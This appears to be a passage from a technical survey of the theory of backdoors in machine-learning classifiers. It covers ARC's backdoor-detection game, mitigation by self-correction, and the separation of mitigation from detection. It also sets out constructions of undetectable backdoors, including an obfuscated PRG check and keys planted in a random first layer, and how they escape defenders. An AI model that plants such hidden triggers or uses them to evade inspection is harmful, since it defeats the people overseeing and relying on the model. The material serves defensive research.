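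Advantages add up along the chain, so (f, x) and (f*, x*) are computationally indistinguishable, and an efficient defender wins with probability at most ½ plus a negligible amount. This bound is an average over random keys K, whereas the attacker in the game must choose a particular f. But for at least one key, the defender does no better than its average, and the attacker can use that key because it knows the defender's strategy. More labelled examples don't help the defender, which could already produce them by running the circuit on random inputs.

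A defender with unlimited computing power would almost never lose this game. If n = 100 and the circuits can be described in a million bits, their VC dimension d is at most a million, and the voting defence loses with probability at most 15dε, which is about 10^(−23). So the circuit contains all the information needed to recognise the trigger, and the only difficulty is extracting it. Anyone who has K can recognise the trigger at once by computing C_K on the input and comparing the result with the circuit's answer.

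Any such theorem needs a hardness assumption. If P equalled NP, a learner could quickly find a small circuit that fits its examples, so polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable and the voting defence would work on them. The existence of iO is much the stronger of the two assumptions here. ARC suggests that a private puncturable function, whose punctured key also hides the location of the puncture, might replace both tools. Any hardness assumption could turn out to be false. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in October 2026 that their AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve. Researchers had not yet independently verified the proofs. Even if correct, the proofs would not directly break existing encryption, and Theorem 5.5 does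 not rest on that hypothesis.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* proves a related impossibility result using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The attacker only sends queries and doesn't tamper with the model. These queries look like ordinary data but cause errors in every model that a defender with given resources could train. In the construction, the attacker needs fewer resources than the defender. The paper also proves a partial converse, that any task allowing such an attack yields a cryptographic primitive, so these attacks exist only where cryptography is possible.

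### Decision trees and the depth test

A decision tree examines one input bit at a time, branches left or right depending on its value, and ends at a leaf that holds the output. Its size is its number of leaves. Christiano and colleagues show that for trees of polynomial size and uniform D, the defender only needs to run the tree once on the input it received, count the different bits the tree examined, and reject if there are too many. This count is the depth of the leaf.

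Suppose every tree in the class has at most 1,000 leaves, ε is 2^(−40) (about one in a trillion), and the defender rejects at depth 20 or more.

An honest input is unlikely to get that far. Under uniform D, a leaf at depth 20 receives one input in 2^20, because all 20 bits must take the right values, and deeper leaves receive fewer. There are at most 1,000 leaves, so a random input reaches depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%.

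The trigger x* reaches a leaf of f at some depth a and a leaf of f* at some depth b, and the two leaves hold different outputs. The two paths together examine at most a + b bits, so at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs agree with x* on every examined bit. These inputs reach the same two leaves as x*, so f and f* disagree on all of them. A valid f* can disagree with f on at most a fraction 2^(−40) of inputs, so a + b is at least 40.

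Since the trigger is a random input, f takes it to depth 19 or less with probability at least 99.9%. The depth b in the backdoored tree is then at least 21, and the defender rejects. So the defender fails on at most about 0.1% of honest inputs and 0.1% of triggers.

To change the answer for one input in a trillion, an attacker can replace a leaf at depth 10 with a chain of 30 further questions ending in a leaf with the opposite output. A tree can only single out such a rare input with many questions, which is why the defender counts them.

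For trees with at most s leaves, the defender rejects when 2^(−depth) is at most δ/s, and the guarantee requires ε < δ²/s². For 1,000 leaves and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), this means rejecting at depth 17 or more and tolerating only ε below one in ten billion. With unlimited time, the voting defence would tolerate an ε of roughly δ/s, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is about 100,000 times larger. The depth test is very fast, but it guarantees success only against much rarer backdoors.

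The defense also needs uniformly distributed inputs. Suppose D picks the all-zeros input or the all-ones input, each with probability one half. Half of the honest inputs might then end at a leaf of depth 20, and the defender would reject all of those. The fields in real loan applications also depend on each other, since people with higher incomes ask for larger loans. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a similar approach would work for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even without uniform inputs, but they don't prove it.

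Decision trees show that defence can be faster than learning, but not that it can succeed where learning fails. As far as Christiano and colleagues know, it is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can learn polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples alone, but one exists that uses membership queries. Each of its queries is individually a uniformly random input, so the queries are unlikely to hit any of the attacker's rare disagreements, and the voting defence works. The depth test is faster, because it evaluates the function only once. Learning algorithms for trees generally evaluate it at least n times, and the voting defence repeats this for every vote.

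### Mechanistic defences and Read's formula

The depth test uses the path the tree took to its answer. Unlike the voting defence, it doesn't run the tree on other inputs or try to reconstruct f. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits the function's structure in this way.

The next step is to try the idea on Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with AND, OR and NOT gates. A defender could run the formula on its input, note which pair of bits arrives at each gate, and work out how often that pair would arrive for a random input. A backdoor has to react to something rare, so one might expect the trigger would send some gate a pair that it almost never receives on random inputs.

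Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this test. Write ab for "a AND b" and ∨ for OR. The original function is f = xₙxₙ₋₁, which outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored formula works through the bits one at a time:

f* = (…((x₁ ∨ xₙx₂)x₂ ∨ xₙx₃)x₃ ∨ … ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁)xₙ₋₁.

With n = 4, this is ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃. Multiplying out the inner bracket gives x₁x₂ ∨ x₄x₂. Adding x₄x₃ and multiplying by x₃ gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃. The middle term is redundant because x₄x₃ is 1 whenever x₄x₂x₃ is 1. So f* = x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, which differs from f = x₄x₃ only on the input 1110.

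For any n, f and f* differ only on the input whose last bit is 0 and whose other bits are all 1. Yet on a uniformly random input, every gate of f* receives each possible pair of bits with probability at least 1/8. With n = 41, the trigger is one input in about two trillion, but the pair of bits it gives each gate is one that the gate often receives on other inputs.

The reason is that the formula carries a running value whose meaning depends on xₙ. If xₙ is 1, the running value after step k is xₖ, so it behaves like a coin toss. If xₙ is 0, the running value is the product x₁x₂…xₖ, which is almost always 0 after a few steps. On the trigger, xₙ is 0 but the running value stays at 1 to the end. However, no gate receives both the running value and xₙ. Each gate receives a running value of 1, which is common because half of all inputs have xₙ = 1, and each of its other input bits also has a common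 value.

Rewriting f* as x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁ makes the backdoor stand out, because the part x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ is 1 for only one input in 2^(n−1). Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a defence that rewrites the formula before testing it. However, no efficient procedure can give every pair of equivalent formulas the same final form unless P equals NP, because it would decide whether two formulas are equivalent. For circuits, such a procedure would also be a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator, since its output would depend only on what the circuit computes. So a practical defence would have to use rewriting that exposes only some backdoors.

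A defender could also check pairs of values anywhere in the formula, not just pairs that meet at a gate. This would catch Read's example, because xₙ = 0 together with a running value of 1 late in the formula is very rare. An attacker could presumably respond by spreading the evidence over three or more values, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of values in each.

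ARC was keen to see more mechanistic defences when it published the paper, but few have appeared. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) addresses the broader problem of flagging outputs that a model produces through abnormal internal processing. It notes that methods for this remain rare, and that most related work deals with the narrower task of detecting or removing backdoors. Its own method measures how far trusted data accounts for the model's output, and deliberately avoids analysing the network's internal representations. *Returning to ARC*, a post by ARC's executive director, describes the organisation's main research programme as finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks' behaviour and using them to detect misalignment. The programme is much broader than the backdoor game, and the post calls it an ambitious bet.

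### Circuits of logarithmic depth

In Question 7.1, Christiano and colleagues ask whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions. Depth is the largest number of gates in a row between an input and the output, and a circuit of this class with 1,000 inputs might have a depth of a few dozen. The class lies between decision trees, which can be defended in a single evaluation, and polynomial-size circuits in general, which no efficient defender can handle under the assumptions above. Logarithmic-depth circuits of polynomial size compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, so Read's example is also an obstacle here.

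Kearns and Valiant's result on cube roots already suggested that no efficient algorithm can learn this class. Ding and colleagues have since added support by constructing pseudorandom functions of logarithmic depth from any of three standard assumptions, one of which is the hardness of Learning With Errors. By the argument about learners above, each of these functions rules out efficient learning of the class when the learner may query the function.

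The tree construction doesn't have logarithmic depth, because it applies the generator once for every input bit, each time to the result of the previous step. Handling a larger block of input bits at each level leaves only a few levels, but choosing among the many branches at each level again takes a circuit of logarithmic depth. Ding and colleagues have the circuit fetch everything it needs for these choices at the start, and they shorten the seed to the square root of its length at each level. With seeds of 65,536, 256 and 16 bits, for example, the depths of the levels are in the ratio 16:8:4. However many levels there are, their total depth stays below twice that of the first. Very short seeds are no longer secret from a polynomial-time attacker, so the security proof for the lower levels uses an argument that doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power.

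These functions make learning harder, but they don't answer Question 7.1. To extend the attack of Theorem 5.5 to shallow circuits, the attacker would need a puncturable function that can be evaluated in logarithmic depth. The attacker would also need an obfuscator whose output has logarithmic depth, because f and f* must belong to the class. The definition of iO guarantees only that the obfuscated circuit has polynomial size, not that it has logarithmic depth.

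A defence would have to handle all formulas, including those written to mislead it, such as Read's, and it could not work by learning. It would give the first natural example of a class that an efficient defender can protect but an efficient learner can't learn. Christiano and colleagues consider finding such an example a central challenge for further research. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack or a defence.

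## 2022 to 2025: removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't tell whether Snoogle's classifier has a backdoor, or whether a given application is a trigger, can still try to get answers that Snoogle can't influence. This approach, called mitigation, removes or neutralises a possible backdoor without determining whether one is present. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested a simple form of it in 2022. Goldwasser and one of those colleagues, with other coauthors, developed the idea into a theory in a 2024 paper that appeared at the STOC theory conference in 2025.

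### Averaging over noisy copies

The 2022 remedy adapts randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a defence against adversarial examples. The bank adds random noise to many copies of an application, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. The noise must spread somewhat further than the change that turns an input into a trigger. Noisy copies of the trigger then look much like noisy copies of the original input, so both get nearly the same votes.

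For normally distributed noise, this overlap gives a guarantee that holds for any classifier. Suppose the trigger is at distance γ from the original input, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every input value. Averaged over the noise, the classifier's +1 and −1 answers for the original and the trigger differ by at most about 0.8γ/σ. A signature hidden in 513 lowest-order bits of an image moves the image by at most 0.09, if colour values run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.18, the averages differ by at most 0.4. So if the classifier gives the same answer on more than 70% of noisy copies of the original, the trigger can't change the majority answer.

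The bank needs to know γ to choose σ. Goldwasser and colleagues warned that an attacker who knows the noise in advance can choose triggers that survive it. They also warned that the noise needed to stop a backdoor may make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

Their own backdoor for random Fourier features has this property. Adding its key flips the answer at nearly every point, including the noisy copies, so the average for the trigger is almost the negative of the average for the original, however much noise the bank adds. Heavy noise also makes the two averages nearly equal, so both must be close to zero. With σ ten times the length of the key, both lie within about 0.04 of zero, and the winning label gets at most about 52% of the votes.

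The 2024 paper also objects that smoothing relies on the classifier being right at most points near the input. Snoogle could target one applicant by corrupting the classifier's answers for all files close to that applicant's. Nearly every noisy copy of the applicant's file would then get the wrong answer, but the classifier's measured accuracy would barely change because so few real applications are that close to the file.

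### Handwashing and self-correction

Goldwasser and colleagues explain their 2024 approach with an analogy from Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper. People can't see germs on their hands, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

The washing method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo n, but returns a wrong number on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, we pick a random number u and use P to compute x + u, y − u, and the sum of those two results. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 85 and u = 60, the correct results are 97, 25 and 22, and 22 equals 37 + 85 modulo 100.

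All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. If we repeat this 1,001 times with fresh values of u and take the most common result, the chance of an error falls below one in a billion for large n. We don't need to know which inputs P gets wrong.

Errors chosen by an attacker are harder to correct than randomly scattered ones. An attacker could make P wrong on every sum that begins with 37, which is only 1% of all additions when n = 100, and the first of the three answers would then always be wrong for x = 37. A defence against an attacker has to use queries that are each uniformly random. For a linear function f modulo n, a 1990 method by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld does this by computing f(x) as f(u) + f(x − u), where u and x − u are each uniformly random whatever x is. If the attacker has corrupted a fraction p of the inputs, an attempt fails with probability at most 2p.

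Smoothing queries the model at points near the suspicious input, where an attacker would put the errors. Self-correction instead queries points spread over the whole domain, then uses known properties of the function to infer its value at the suspicious input.

### What counts as a clean model

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor very broadly, as any procedure that picks, with bad intent, one of the many functions that have a low error rate on a given population. The population here is the distribution of real applications together with their correct decisions.

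A defender first fixes a canonical distribution of clean models. It may depend on the population, but not on the model that the provider delivers. It could be, for example, the distribution of models that the bank would get by training honestly itself. A mitigator then receives the delivered model, which it can query, and random labelled examples from the population. It is secure if, for every delivered model with a low enough error rate,

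- the distribution of its output is almost the same as the canonical distribution, and
- its output is accurate on the population, except with negligible probability.

In the strictest version, "almost the same" means that the total variation distance is negligible. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. So even a test with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the mitigator's output from a model drawn from the canonical distribution. The final models therefore have almost the same distribution whether the provider is honest or Snoogle, so whatever Snoogle hid in its model has almost no effect.

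The bank can check the delivered model's error rate itself on a modest number of labelled examples. It generally can't check whether the correct decisions have the structure the mitigator relies on, such as being nearly linear. Goldwasser and colleagues call the existence of this structure the only security assumption. This assumption is about the world, not the model, and Snoogle has no control over it.

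### Cleaning a whole model

A global mitigator outputs an entire clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one for inputs of n bits, written as +1 and −1, that are uniformly distributed. It uses the fact that any function of such bits is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. The majority of three bits, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is τ-heavy if each of its weights is either zero or at least τ in size, so this one is ½-heavy. The mitigator assumes that the correct labels are close to some τ-heavy function. It works as follows:

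1. It queries the delivered model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the parities with large weights without trying all 2^n of them.
2. It estimates the weight of each parity on this list from labelled examples drawn from the population.
3. It returns the weighted sum of the listed parities, or the sign of this sum if the labels are +1 and −1.

The delivered model affects only the list, and every sufficiently accurate model produces the same list. Suppose the correct labels are close to the majority function above. The theorem requires both the majority function and the delivered model to be within (τ/6)² of the correct labels in average squared error. For τ = ½, each is within a root-mean-square distance of 1/12 from the labels, so the two are at most 1/6 apart, and no parity's weight can differ between them by more than 1/6. The four genuine parities therefore have weights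 of at least 1/3 in the delivered model, while all the others have weights of at most 1/6, so Goldreich–Levin can reliably separate the two groups.

The method would fail with a looser limit. If the permitted squared error were τ² instead, one provider could deliver a model that lacks one genuine parity of weight τ, and another could deliver a model that lacks a different one. The two lists would then differ, so the provider would have influenced the result.

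The heavy functions include all shallow decision trees and all functions that depend on only a few of the input bits. With 1,000 bits, of which about ten matter, the known way to learn such a function from random examples takes on the order of 1000^10 = 10^30 steps, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. The mitigator, by contrast, runs in polynomial time. But τ is only 0.002 in this example, so the bank can use the mitigator only if the provider's model is wrong on at most (τ/12)² of all inputs, or one in 36 million.

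### Cleaning one answer at a time

A local mitigator takes one input x*, which the attacker may choose, and returns only the clean answer for x*. Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions are for models that output a number, such as a credit score. The simplest assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region and the correct scores are close to a linear function except on a small fraction of inputs.

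The 1990 trick fails here because the region has no wrap-around, unlike arithmetic modulo n. If u is a random point in the region, x* − u may lie outside it, where nothing is known about the model. So the mitigator draws two points, x and x', on the same line through x*, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. It gets the model's scores at x and x', extrapolates linearly from them to estimate the score at x*, repeats this with new pairs of points and returns the median estimate.

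The second point, x', is drawn from the segment that runs from x* through x to the boundary, and the correct rule puts nearly all the probability close to the boundary. If x' were picked uniformly on the segment, and the region were a ball in 100 dimensions with x* at its centre, x' would fall within half a radius of the centre half the time, although that inner part holds only 1/2^100 of the volume. Snoogle could then corrupt the whole inner part without any visible loss of accuracy.

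This makes the extrapolation long. If x and x' are 98% and 99% of the way to the boundary, and the model's scores there are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the predicted score at the centre is off by about 0.2. In general, the errors grow in proportion to the number of input variables n, and the theorem requires an accuracy of δ/(20n) on most inputs to guarantee an answer within δ. For a credit score with 100 input variables that should be right to within 10 points, both the model and the linear approximation to the correct scores have to be accurate to 0.005 points on nearly all applications, and few real scores are that close to linear.

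In return, the mitigator needs no labelled examples, and its number of queries doesn't depend on n, while learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. An extension to polynomials of degree d uses d + 1 points on each line. It can increase errors by a factor of up to about (nd²)^d, which is more than 700 million for n = 100 and d = 3, ignoring constants.

Security here is weaker than for the global mitigator. Snoogle can't move the answer out of a band of width δ on either side of the ideal answer, but inside the band it has full control. A bank that approves everyone above a fixed score would still let Snoogle decide the cases near the cutoff. Goldwasser and colleagues offer two improvements:

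- If the noise in the correct scores is harmless and independent of the input, the mitigator can use labelled examples to measure the constant bias that Snoogle has introduced and subtract it. Snoogle can then make answers more variable but can't push them up or down on average. The errors also grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n, which for n = 1,000 means roughly 500 instead of 1,000.
- The mitigator can round the answer to a grid with a random offset. With a spacing of 100δ, the rounded answer differs from the rounded ideal answer at most about 1% of the time, but it may be off by up to 101δ.

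### Why mitigation has to be cheaper than retraining

A bank with enough correctly labelled applications could discard Snoogle's classifier and train its own. Mitigation is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new classifier, and the suspicious model helps only by letting the bank query it on any input.

Feldman proved in 2009 that such queries don't help an algorithm that has to work for every possible distribution. If an algorithm learns well with queries on any population, we can draw a large random sample, treat it as the whole population and run the algorithm on it. The sample contains the answer to every query that matters, so the algorithm never needs the outside source. By VC theory, a function with low error on a large enough sample also has low error on the real population. This gives a learner that uses only random examples and takes hardly more time.

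If Snoogle is honest and its classifier always decides correctly, mitigating the classifier amounts to learning the correct decisions with queries. So a mitigator that worked for every population couldn't be much more efficient than learning from scratch.

The argument fails for a mitigator that only has to handle uniformly distributed inputs, because a finite sample is not uniformly distributed over the whole domain. Queries can help greatly in that setting. For example, cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can learn a parity from random examples with noisy labels, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds it efficiently with queries.

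The correct labels also need some structure that links one input to others. If each label were an independent coin toss, a query would reveal the answer on only one input. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a learner using about 2(k + q) examples could then replace a mitigator that uses k examples and q queries. All these limits apply to mitigators that only query the model, and one that reads the weights might do better.

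### Two models of defence compared

Christiano and colleagues and Goldwasser and colleagues developed their theories at about the same time in 2024, and made nearly opposite choices.

| | Backdoor game | Secure mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution and the true function | the attacker | nature, from a family that the defender knows |
| Who chooses the input x* | a random draw | the attacker |
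| Labels | match the true function exactly | may be noisy |
| What the defender can see | the complete model | answers to queries only |
| Correctly labelled examples | none, since the model itself labels them | available, and some constructions use them |
| Goal | recover the original function's answer on x* | give an accurate answer that the attacker couldn't influence |

Because of this difference in goals, a mitigator can let the attacker choose x*, which would make the backdoor game hopeless for the defender. The mitigator turns two nearly identical functions into almost the same clean model, without having to tell which is the original. If the two functions disagree on x*, the mitigator's answer there must therefore be wrong for one of them.

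Mitigation can also remove correct behavior from honest models. Suppose an honest classifier has correctly learned that one very unusual applicant deserves a loan, as an exception to the general pattern. A mitigator would remove this exception along with any backdoor. The bank would also never find out whether an application was a trigger, so it couldn't investigate who sent it.

The two theories' results are also compatible. The attack on polynomial-size circuits in the backdoor game relies on obfuscation, which doesn't hinder a mitigator that never looks inside the model. The mitigator's success depends on the true labels. If they come from a pseudorandom function, querying the model on other inputs doesn't help.

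*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* falls between the two. Its attacker chooses the inputs, as in secure mitigation, but the defender only has to flag a batch of inputs on which its model would err. The paper gives a rule of thumb that a defender with a computing budget of about T² can build such a defence, whenever one exists, against an attacker with a budget of T.

### When mitigation is possible and detection is not

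Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether mitigation can succeed where detection is impossible. In their setting, an honest trainer publishes a model f, and an attacker studies f and sends an input x. A defence by detection must flag x if f answers it incorrectly. A defence by mitigation can compute its own answer, and must flag x if that answer is wrong. Neither may flag more than a few ordinary inputs.

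For classification, where each input has one correct label, a detector can be turned into a mitigator and vice versa. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns f(x) along with its flag. A mitigator becomes a detector if it compares its own answer with f(x) and flags x when they differ. The two answers must differ when f is wrong and the mitigator is right, and they usually agree on ordinary inputs because both are usually right.

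The comparison breaks down for generative tasks, where a question may have many valid answers. Two good language models rarely write the same reply, so a detector of this type would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that the gap can be real. They construct a generative task in which, for any number K of training examples,

- a mitigator that draws about √K fresh examples after seeing the attacker's input succeeds against every efficient attacker who uses far fewer than K examples, and
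- no detector succeeds, even if it may draw any polynomial number of examples and the attacker only a constant number.

With a million training examples, about a thousand fresh ones are enough for the mitigator, ignoring constants.

Every question in this task has a level. A question of level k includes a short proof that whoever wrote it knew k different digital signatures, without revealing them. Signatures come only from the training examples. A valid answer to a question of level k is itself a question of level at least k + √k. Ordinary questions have low levels, and half of them are encrypted.

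The attacker starts with a level 1 question and keeps feeding the model's answers back to it. Each valid answer raises the level, and after about 2√K rounds (2,000 for a million examples) the level would exceed the number of signatures the model could have learned, so the model must fail before then. The attacker encrypts the question it fails on and sends that. A detector can't tell this question from an ordinary encrypted one of low level, and it can't check the model's answer because that is encrypted too.

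The mitigator combines the signatures it held back during training with those from the fresh examples. The attacker can't ask a question at a level much above what the published model could prove, so these few extra signatures are enough to answer it. The mitigator computes its answer under fully homomorphic encryption and never learns the question's level.

The proof assumes a form of this encryption that also lets the attacker encrypt questions with its own keys. Otherwise a trainer might publish a model that is deliberately weaker on unencrypted questions than on encrypted ones, and the attacker couldn't check where it fails on the encrypted ones. The proof also assumes strongly unforgeable signatures and short proofs of knowledge that reveal nothing else.

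Gluch and Goldwasser point out that the mitigator's √K extra examples need not be collected late. The trainer could draw them in advance and store them, provided they stay out of the published model. The mitigator succeeds because it knows something the attacker couldn't learn from studying f. In a related task, the mitigator relies on extra computing time instead of extra examples. Each question certifies how many steps of a long calculation have been done, and the mitigator continues the calculation from there.

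Both tasks are artificial, and their mitigators don't use the published model when they answer, so they provide little evidence about whether a language model becomes safer by reasoning for longer. The experimental evidence that Gluch and Goldwasser cite is mixed. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models became more robust to many kinds of attack when they used more computation to answer. In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested defences that adapt to each input against attacks designed to defeat them, and found that none improved on fixed defences and all were slower.

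The separation also doesn't extend directly to the bank's problem, because Snoogle is not an honest trainer. Gluch and Goldwasser note that when the trainer may have planted a backdoor, it is no longer clear that detection and mitigation are equivalent even for classification.

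## 2024 to 2026: which networks can carry such backdoors

The 2022 proofs that a backdoor is undetectable even to someone who can read the weights cover only networks with one hidden layer and a random first layer. Snoogle's customers mostly buy deeper networks, with every layer trained. Since 2024, several groups have tried to extend the proofs to such networks. A proof of undetectability always compares a backdoored model with an honest one, and each group had to restrict what the honest model could look like.

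### Obfuscated networks

In their 2024 paper on obfuscated neural networks, Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to extend undetectable backdoors to deep networks and language models. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the method converts the network into a Boolean circuit, embeds the backdoor with cryptographic tools, and converts the circuit back into a network.

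Since iO protects only programs that agree on every input, it can't hide a backdoor by itself. A standard cryptographic trick gets round this:

1. Start from the obfuscated honest network.
2. Add a check before obfuscating. It feeds n bits of the input to a pseudorandom generator and compares the result with a fixed random string of 2n bits. The generator misses nearly all strings of that length, so the check almost certainly never passes. The network behaves as before, and iO hides the addition.
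3. Replace the random string with the generator's output on a seed that the provider knows. No efficient test can notice the replacement, but the check now passes for any input that carries the seed.

In this simple version, a customer who sees one trigger also sees the seed, so a provider who wants to sell triggers needs a signature check as well.

The argument starts from an obfuscated honest network because anyone can tell an obfuscated network from a plain one. An honest firm might obfuscate its models to stop customers from copying them, but a cautious bank could refuse to buy any obfuscated model. iO is also far too slow for networks of practical size.

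### Three conditions on a deep network

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deep networks that needs no obfuscation. Their honest networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a matrix of independent standard normal numbers and returns only m results, with m much smaller than n. Training never changes this matrix.
- The later layers may stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by bounded factors.
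- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first condition is less odd than it sounds, because random matrices roughly preserve distances and so compress data well. With m = 100, the rescaled distance between two given inputs is within about 7% of the original.

The second condition excludes ordinary ReLU units, which turn all negative numbers into 0 and so give many different inputs the same output. It allows leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01. It also requires each layer to have at least as many units as the layer before. A classifier that ends in ten class scores, or in a single yes or no, usually breaks this rule, and the theorem doesn't cover the bank's loan classifier. It suits networks that produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an image or a text for use by other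 programs.

Without the third condition, anyone could easily find two real-valued inputs with the same first-layer output by solving m linear equations in n unknowns. The problem becomes hard when the solution must consist of small whole numbers.

### Colliding inputs

The backdoor gives its holder colliding inputs, meaning two different inputs whose outputs are almost the same. It doesn't flip labels. The key z is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and for every input x the network gives nearly the same output on x and x + z.

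Suppose the first layer has a single row with weights 0.9, −1.4 and 0.5, and z is (1, 1, 1). The weights add up to 0, so adding z to the input doesn't change the row's output. The inputs (120, 40, 200) and (121, 41, 201) both give 152.

To plant such a key, the provider draws z at random. For each row, it then draws n ordinary random weights and corrects them slightly so that their products with the entries of z add up to almost exactly zero. With n = 10,000, the sum before the correction is typically about 100, and spreading the correction over all the weights moves each by about 0.01, compared with a typical weight size of about 1. Everything after the first layer proceeds as in honest training.

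These corrections don't leave a clear trace, because honest matrices have such keys too. In an example with n = 10,000 and m = 100, z counts as a key if every row's sum lies within 250 × 2^(−100) of zero. An honest row meets this condition for a given z with probability about 2^(−99), and all 100 rows meet it with probability about 2^(−9,900). There are 2^10,000 possible z's, so an honest matrix has about 2^100 keys on average. The provider knows a key for the matrix it corrected, but nobody can efficiently find one for an honest matrix.

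A matrix with 10% more keys than average is 10% more likely under the planting procedure than under honest sampling. If every matrix had the same number of keys, planting one would not change the distribution of matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore had to prove that the number of keys varies little between honest matrices. The typical relative variation is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, and it determines how well the backdoor is hidden.

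### Theorem 7 with numbers

Theorem 7 of the paper states that any efficient training procedure that meets the three conditions has a backdoored version such that

- the total variation distance between the honest and the backdoored model, with all their weights, is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithms, and
- the backdoor strength, the factor by which the key's holder outdoes everyone else, is at least about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β).

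Here β is the distortion of the later layers, the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which they can stretch a distance. The first part needs no hardness assumption, so it holds against testers with unlimited computing power. The second part assumes that worst-case lattice problems are hard.

For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1. If an honest and a backdoored model are equally likely, no test can be right more than about 55% of the time. One simple test, which adds up the squares of all one million first-layer weights, does slightly better than chance. For an honest matrix the sum is 1,000,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. For a backdoored matrix the average is lower by 100, because each row has lost its component along z. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the test is right about 51.4% of the time.

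This edge is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, so a tester can improve their accuracy by examining more models. A regulator who averaged the sums from 2,000 separately trained Snoogle models, either all honest or all backdoored in this way, could tell which with about 94% accuracy, but a bank that buys one model can't do this.

The backdoor's strength is on the order of 2^100, or about 10^30. Two inputs that differ by z are 100 apart, and a first layer without the backdoor would normally place them about 1,000 apart. The planted layer places them within about 2 × 10^(−27). Without the key, changing one pixel by one grey level moves each of the 100 outputs by roughly 1. The lattice assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can improve on this by more than a tiny power of m.

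Dividing by √(nm) = 1,000 gives a guaranteed strength of about 10^27 if the later layers distort nothing. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. In a network of ten layers with leaky ReLU units of slope 0.01, the units alone can contribute a distortion of 10^20, which reduces the guaranteed strength to about 10^7. If each of the nine later weight matrices also stretches some directions ten times as much as others, the guaranteed strength falls below 1 and is no longer useful. Bogdanov and colleagues prove exponential strength for much larger distortions, but only for very large n.

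Ordinary computer arithmetic imposes another limit. The proof allows arbitrary precision, but networks typically store weights as numbers of 32 bits or fewer. Rounding 10,000 weights to 32 bits shifts each first-layer output by a few millionths, so the gap between colliding inputs can't be close to 10^(−27).

### Why nobody else can find a collision

If someone without the key finds two different inputs with almost the same output, the first layer's outputs for them must also be close, because the later layers shrink distances only by a bounded factor. The difference between the two inputs is then a list of small whole numbers, not all zero, that the matrix sends almost to zero. An efficient method for finding such lists for random matrices would solve lattice problems in the worst case.

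The lattice result concerns honest matrices, but this person holds a planted one. A total variation distance of 0.1 isn't enough to extend this result to planted matrices, because a method that works 5% of the time might work only on planted ones. The proof therefore also bounds the Rényi divergence, which is more sensitive to events that are rare under one distribution and common under the other. With this bound, a method that succeeds with probability p on planted matrices succeeds with probability at least about p² on honest ones. A success rate of 5% would become at least about 0.25%, which is still enough to contradict the assumption.

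Two small experiments accompany the proof. In the first, Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. A linear classifier on the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for linear models alone, so the three conditions don't prevent useful learning. But this network's first layer reduced the 784 input numbers only to 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is about 8. With these values, the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

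The second experiment tested single matrices with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30. The planted key gave an output hundreds of millions of times smaller than the best that three other algorithms could find. This key was much stronger than the theorem allows at this size, so a matrix without a planted key would almost certainly have no key of similar strength. A tester with unlimited time could therefore detect the planting by searching for such a key. It is an open question whether an efficient test could also detect it.

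### Proof of ownership

A key that only the trainer knows can also serve as a signature on the model. The trainer keeps z secret until a dispute arises, then reveals it. Anyone can check, with two queries and no access to the weights, that the model gives nearly the same output on z as on the all-zeros input. Nobody without the key could have found such a z efficiently.

Once the trainer reveals z, other people can present it too, so the proof works only once. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest turning it into a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a judge that the trainer knows a suitable z without revealing it. They expect this to be practical because the check is simple.

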